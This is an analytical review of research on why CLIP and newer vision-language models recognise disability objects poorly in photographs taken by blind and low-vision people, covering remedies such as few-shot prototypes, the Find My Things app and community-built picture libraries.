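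The products test is much harder than the CLIP test in one respect, because the model has no list of 20 names to choose from and must often read small print. This probably explains why framing matters so much more in this test. In one picture of a Sprite Zero multipack, the brand name was out of frame but "zero" was visible. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper and the other three models called it Pepsi. A test that asked only for "soft drink" would have counted all four answers as correct. The percentages therefore show that poor pictures still caused many errors, but not whether these models are more robust than CLIP. Garg and colleagues also had too few pictures with bad lighting or obstruction to estimate their effects, so their study has no estimate to compare with the largest loss in ORBIT.

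Models released in 2026 are still sensitive to blur. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on photographs of objects with eight levels of artificial blur. Accuracy fell in all 14, and in seven the loss was statistically equivalent to that of sighted people who named objects in the same photographs. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because strong blur destroys the information needed to recognize an object. The errors that Garg and colleagues found are different, because sighted people could still describe those pictures. Chen tested only blur and did not use photographs taken by BLV people, so it remains unclear how much the newest models have improved at handling the combinations of faults in real BLV photographs.

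### Colour words and material words

Massiceti and colleagues cite earlier research in which BLV people commonly described their belongings by touch rather than by sight. Someone who cannot see that a mug is yellow may still know that it is plastic. If CLIP is less accurate with such descriptions, an app built on it will work less well for these users even when their pictures are perfect.

Three annotators gave each of 208 ORBIT objects a colour from a list of 20 and a material from a list of 23. The researchers put the colour or material before the object's name, as in "yellow mug" or "plastic cup". They then ran the 20-label task twice, once with colours in all the labels and once with materials. CLIP was on average 7.1 points more accurate with colours, and all 25 variants did better with them. Larger encoders and more training data narrowed the difference only slightly.

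The researchers also used CLIPScore to measure how closely each wording matched the pictures. They expected the name alone to score lowest and the name with both adjectives to score highest.

| Wording | Clean frames | Cluttered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 24.07 | 22.81 |
| Material + name | 23.88 | 21.92 |
| Colour + name | 25.20 | 22.73 |
| Colour + material + name | 24.76 | 21.86 |

Adding the material to the object's name lowered the score in both clean and cluttered frames. Adding the colour raised the score in clean frames but lowered it slightly in cluttered ones, where a colour word may help less because other things in the picture have colours too.

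These scores suggest that material words make the match worse, but they do not fully explain the 7.1-point difference. Classification also depends on how well a label stands out from the other 19, and colours may distinguish household objects better than materials do. If half the objects in a task are plastic, the word "plastic" does little to separate them, however well CLIP matches it to images. Comparing objects that share a colour with objects that share a material would separate these two explanations. Massiceti and colleagues don't report accuracy for the names alone in this test, so it is also unclear whether colours helped, materials hurt, or both.

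Massiceti and colleagues suggest that CLIP has seen too few material words in training. They counted the words in the phrases they had already extracted from the captions of three pre-training datasets. In LAION-400M, the calculation is:

- colours: 475,060 mentions / 20 words = 23,753 per word
- materials: 131,876 mentions / 23 words = 5,734 per word
- ratio: 23,753 / 5,734 = 4.1

The ratio is 3.9 in LAION-2B and 3.8 in DataComp-1B. It probably overstates the difference, because the search pattern that mishandles "guide cane" would also split "leather bag", because both words are nouns, but keep "black bag" together. By this count, "suede" is more than twice as common as "leather" in LAION-400M, which is hard to believe for web captions. The lists are also uneven, since they count "light" and "dark" as colours and "patterned" as a material.

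The names ORBIT's contributors typed do not show a preference for describing objects by touch. About 20 of the roughly 350 distinct names mention a colour, such as "blue headphones" and "lime green marker", but only "styrofoam cup" and "brown leather bracelet" clearly mention a material. This does not contradict the earlier research, because many contributors may have some sight and a short name for an app is not a full description. But material words can explain very little of the 15-point gap, since the labels in that comparison hardly used them.

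The study uses colour and material as proxies for a wider difference in language. A person might also describe an object by its texture, weight, shape, usual location or purpose, none of which the study tested. Sighted people can also recognise materials such as wood and glass by eye, so material is not a purely tactile property. CLIP may do even worse with words such as "ridged" or "heavy", which sighted people have less reason to include in captions.

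## What reduces the gap

Massiceti and colleagues tried to help CLIP recognise disability objects by showing it a few example pictures of each object and, separately, by replacing the object's name with a longer description. They tested both methods on ORBIT, a set of videos that blind and low-vision (BLV) people made of their own belongings. They did not test either method on web pictures, which would probably benefit as well, so the results do not show how much of the 15-point gap between BLV and web pictures would remain. They proposed several other remedies but did not test them.

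### Five example pictures of each object

In few-shot classification, a model receives a few example images of each label before it has to choose. The researchers used a simple method of this kind called ProtoNets, short for prototypical networks. They kept the 20-object tasks from their comparison of disability and everyday objects, but changed how CLIP chooses:

1. Draw five example frames of each of the 20 objects.
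2. Turn each frame into an embedding with CLIP's image encoder.
3. Average the five embeddings of each object, number by number. The result is the object's prototype.
4. Embed a new frame of the target object and measure its distance to all 20 prototypes.
5. Return the object with the nearest prototype.

If *u*₁ to *u*₅ are the example embeddings of object *k*, its prototype is

*c*ₖ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₄ + *u*₅) / 5,

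and the answer for a new embedding *u* is the object with the smallest distance ‖*u* − *c*ₖ‖. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the prototypes were (0.9, 0.1) for a cane and (0.6, 0.5) for an umbrella (all invented). A new picture at (0.8, 0.2) would be 0.14 from the cane and 0.36 from the umbrella, so the answer would be the cane. The method leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. Adding an object takes only five passes through the image encoder and an average.

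For the other remedy, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each object and gave CLIP's text encoder the descriptions instead of the name alone. They did this in two ways, one following Menon and Vondrick and the other following Pratt and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 CLIP variants.

| Frames and objects | Name only | Descriptions (Menon and Vondrick) | Descriptions (Pratt and colleagues) | Five examples |
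|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, disability | 41.8% | 48.3% | 50.1% | 86.2% |
| Clean, everyday | 58.9% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 88.3% |
| Clean, gap in points | 17.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Clutter, disability | 25.8% | 32.1% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Clutter, everyday | 50.9% | 50.2% | 49.4% | 69.1% |
| Clutter, gap in points | 25.1 | 18.1 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

Five examples of each object more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on disability objects in both clean and cluttered frames. The gap between disability and everyday objects nearly closed in clean frames, but stayed at 14 to 15 points in cluttered frames, even with 40 examples of each object. In cluttered frames, CLIP was wrong about 1.5 times as often on disability objects as on everyday ones, with or without the examples.

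Clutter is probably hard for this method because CLIP produces one embedding for the whole frame. If a cane leans against a sofa, the embedding also reflects the sofa and may be closer to another object's prototype than to the cane's. Adding more pictures of the cane does not remove the sofa's effect on that embedding.

The GPT-4 descriptions also narrowed the gap, but partly because accuracy on everyday objects fell. In cluttered frames, the version by Pratt and colleagues left almost the same gap as five examples did, but CLIP recognised disability objects only 34.2% of the time with the descriptions, compared with 54.5% with the examples. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to which remedy is more useful. Descriptions are more practical in that a developer can write them once for all users and nobody has to take pictures.

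### Why some variants gained little

Examples reduced the gap much less for CLIP variants with little pre-training data. For variants trained on fewer than 100 million image-caption pairs, the gap in cluttered frames stayed at about 18 points however many examples they received. For those trained on more than a billion pairs, 40 examples reduced it to 11 points in cluttered frames and to almost nothing in clean ones. Massiceti and colleagues write that the gap was 9 to 10 times larger in the low-data group than in the high-data group, but this can only be true of clean frames, since the gaps in cluttered frames were 18 and 11 points.

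A likely explanation is that ProtoNets can only use distinctions that the image encoder already makes. If an encoder gives images of canes and umbrellas nearly the same embeddings, the average embeddings for the two objects will be nearly the same too. The researchers credit the amount of training data, but the size of the encoder may also matter. Five of the eight variants trained on more than a billion pairs have a ViT-L/14 encoder or larger, compared with one of the eight trained on fewer than 100 million.

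### What the examples have to show

ProtoNets does not use CLIP's text encoder, so its success in clean frames supports the view that zero-shot CLIP mainly lacks the link between an object's name and its picture. The modest gains from descriptions fit this view, because CLIP may match a picture to "long white stick" more accurately than to "guide cane". Rare names are only part of the problem. Accuracy on everyday objects also rose by 29 points in clean frames, probably because examples replaced unhelpful labels such as "cup again".

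This inference depends on whether the example frames and the test frames show the same physical object. The researchers do not say, but the frames very probably do. The 55 disability objects have only 39 distinct names, so the researchers seem to have treated each person's cane as a separate class. An encoder could then succeed by matching a scratch, a sticker or the tablecloth underneath, without grouping canes in general.

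The researchers also don't say whether they took examples and test frames from different videos. ORBIT has about eight videos per object, and neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical. If some examples came from the same video as the test frames, the test was easier than real use.

A new user would therefore probably have to photograph her own cane and the other objects she wants the app to distinguish it from. The result does not show that five pictures of other people's canes would be enough. ORBIT has many canes from different people, so researchers could easily test this by building the prototype from some owners' canes and testing it on the others. The method also would not help someone identify an unfamiliar object, because it can only return objects for which it already has examples.

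### Remedies the study proposed but did not test

In her Microsoft Research Forum talk in June 2024, Massiceti said the two priorities were to better understand how models learn about rare things or adapt to them, and to include more disability content in the large pre-training datasets. The CLIP paper makes more specific proposals for both.

Massiceti and colleagues want developers to report systematically what their pre-training datasets contain. These reports would reveal shortages before training, but they would not improve a model by themselves, and the problems with the paper's own caption counts show how hard shortages are to measure. The researchers also suggest collecting data from the websites of assistive devices and from IncluSet, a platform for disability datasets. Further training on this data could teach a model names such as "Victor Reader Stream", but product photographs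 tend to be sharp and well lit, so they would do little to improve recognition in blurred or dark pictures.

The other proposals concern the app and its user:

- **Teaching with examples.** The developer of the model, the developer of the app or the user could supply the example pictures. A developer's examples would save users the work, but they would show other people's objects.
- **Camera guidance.** An additional model could help the user hold the camera steady or warn about poor light. This would improve the picture itself, at the price of more instructions to follow.
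- **Adding blur to the examples.** If someone's pictures are often blurred, the app could blur the examples in the same way, so that they resemble the pictures it will have to recognise. It would first need to find out what that person's pictures are usually like.

### Find My Things, an app that users teach

Some evidence on these proposals already existed when the CLIP study appeared. A month earlier, in October 2023, Morrison, Grayson and colleagues had published *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI*, which describes Find My Things, an iPhone app that learns to find a BLV user's belongings. Massiceti was one of the app's developers.

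To teach the app an object, the user touches it with the phone, then pulls the phone back towards her shoulder while the camera records. She does this four times, turning the object or changing the surface it sits on between videos. The app picks 20 frames from each video, embeds all 80 and averages the embeddings, as in ProtoNets. This took about 3 seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. When the user later looks for the object, the app compares many smaller sections of the camera picture with the stored average, then uses sounds and vibration to guide her to the best match. Searching section by section may help with clutter, because a small section contains fewer other objects.

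The app uses EfficientNetB0 as its image encoder instead of CLIP. The developers trained this much smaller network on ORBIT. They also tried a CLIP encoder (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B), which was more accurate on ORBIT's test videos (74.8% against 69.8%) but far slower on a phone. Fine-tuning CLIP, which means adjusting its parameters to the user's videos, did not improve accuracy (73.8%) and took 55 seconds on a graphics processor instead of 2.

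Fifteen BLV people tried the app in their own surroundings, without a researcher present. They taught it 58 objects, including two guide dogs and a braille stylus. Teaching an object took 2.4 minutes on average, and all 15 agreed that they had quickly learned how to do it. Morrison and colleagues report a success rate of 83%, meaning that in 71 of 86 searches participants found the object and said the app had helped at least somewhat. This rate excludes another 30 searches with technical errors, such as the phone's position tracking failing or the camera being covered for a long time. If those searches count as failures, as they might for a user, the rate is 61%.

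In the recordings, the app correctly located the object 72.4% of the time when it was in view and within 4 metres. The app had trouble with objects that looked like something else from a distance and with objects that blended into the background, such as a white earbud on a white tile. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people found things faster with this app than by touch or with another app.

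Another limitation is that the app's developers advise against teaching it two similar things, such as a red marker and a green one, because early versions confused them with high confidence. This confusion could be dangerous for someone with two similar medicine bottles. The CLIP test could easily miss the problem because it hardly ever required a choice between two canes.

### Evidence on blur and camera guidance

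Morrison and colleagues also tested how the quality of the teaching frames affects recognition, using 158 ORBIT objects. With only perfect frames, accuracy was 90.5%. It rose to 96.0% when a fifth of the frames had both blur and bad framing, and peaked at 97.0% when four fifths did. The developers say this is because people's later pictures have the same faults, so imperfect examples match them better.

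This supports the idea behind adding blur only indirectly, because the faults were real, whereas the proposal is to add artificial ones, and the encoder was not CLIP. Badly framed images in ORBIT were also often taken close to the object, so the gain may come partly from close-up views. Still, an app that rejects every imperfect example could make recognition worse.

More examples did not always help. Using more than 20 frames per video lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, apparently because faults in the extra frames made the averages of different objects harder to separate. With CLIP, going from 5 to 40 examples did not significantly improve accuracy. Both results suggest that users do not need to spend much time filming.

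*Find My Things* (Wen, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the eight young BLV people who helped design the app of the same name found constant camera instructions tiring and stressful. The app therefore gives feedback only when the object leaves the frame. It does not warn about poor light, the fault that reduced CLIP's accuracy the most in ORBIT. By September 2024, Find My Things was available in Seeing AI, Microsoft's free app for BLV people, according to Microsoft Research.

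### Picture libraries made by disability organisations

In her 2024 talk, Massiceti said her team was developing fair ways to collect data with disabled communities. She is also a co-author of a later project with this aim, the Community Library Creator, which Thieme and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. The web tool helps disability organisations define how AI-generated pictures should show their members and assemble pictures that match the definition.

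Three organisations used it over three months: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, and two for people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States. Each had a paid contract and a lead who worked on the project three days a week. The leads first chose about ten pictures that represented their community well and explained their choices. They turned the explanations into themes, discussed these with members, and set out to collect 400 pictures. For each picture, they noted why it mattered and marked up to five important people or objects. GPT-4o turned these notes into prompts, and three image generators produced about 300 pictures per organisation. The leads rated the results from 1 to 5.

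The main finding is that the organisations wanted different things, even under the same heading. For "work", the American group chose ordinary jobs, while the Kenyan dwarfism group emphasised professional success and leadership. Members also disagreed. At a workshop in Kenya, some blind people from the city feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The project lead had assumed that blind people did not farm, but he later met many blind farmers and added farming as a theme. He also wanted pictures of braille devices to show the user's hands on them, which a label such as "braille display" would not capture.

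Collecting a balanced set was difficult. The blind organisation's library has only 7 pictures of people working in the digital economy and 13 of farming, although the plan was for about 20 per sub-theme. The organisation also decided to leave out group pictures that showed strangers because of concerns about consent.

The project concerns generated pictures of people, so it does not test the gap that the CLIP study measured, which concerns recognising objects in photographs taken by BLV people. Thieme and colleagues have not yet shown that the libraries improve any model. The pictures of braille devices in use might help a model learn what those devices look like, but the organisations chose them because they represent people well.

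A larger library followed on 22 July 2026, when the prosthetics manufacturer Ottobock published two datasets, one on arm prostheses and one on leg prostheses, with about 800 pictures in total. Ottobock's *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026) describes more than 60 contributors from around the world, and a separate Ottobock announcement (2026) confirms that they used the Community Library Creator. The method has spread to another disability, but these pictures are even less related to the objects on which CLIP failed.

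### Objections to collecting more disability data

Even if organisations collect good pictures, filters based on CLIP may keep them out of training data. Thieme and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2024) on this problem. Dataset builders could exempt libraries that people have already checked, or use the pictures to fine-tune a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning suits libraries of this size better anyway, since 400 pictures would be a tiny fraction of the 2.3 billion pairs in LAION-2B.

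Dalal and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that people from marginalised groups may give their time and pictures to a company and get little in return. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* partly answers this by stating that the communities own and manage the libraries. Ottobock's *We’re showing AI what it’s been missing* adds that contributors gave informed consent, and that anyone who downloads the pictures must register and agree to terms of use.

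These rules give contributors more control than web scraping does, and the organisations in the CHI study were also paid. But the rules do not require developers to use the pictures, or to make a product that works better for the people in them. The benefit to BLV people would be clearer if the developers of an assistive app committed in advance to testing it on BLV people's pictures and publishing the results.
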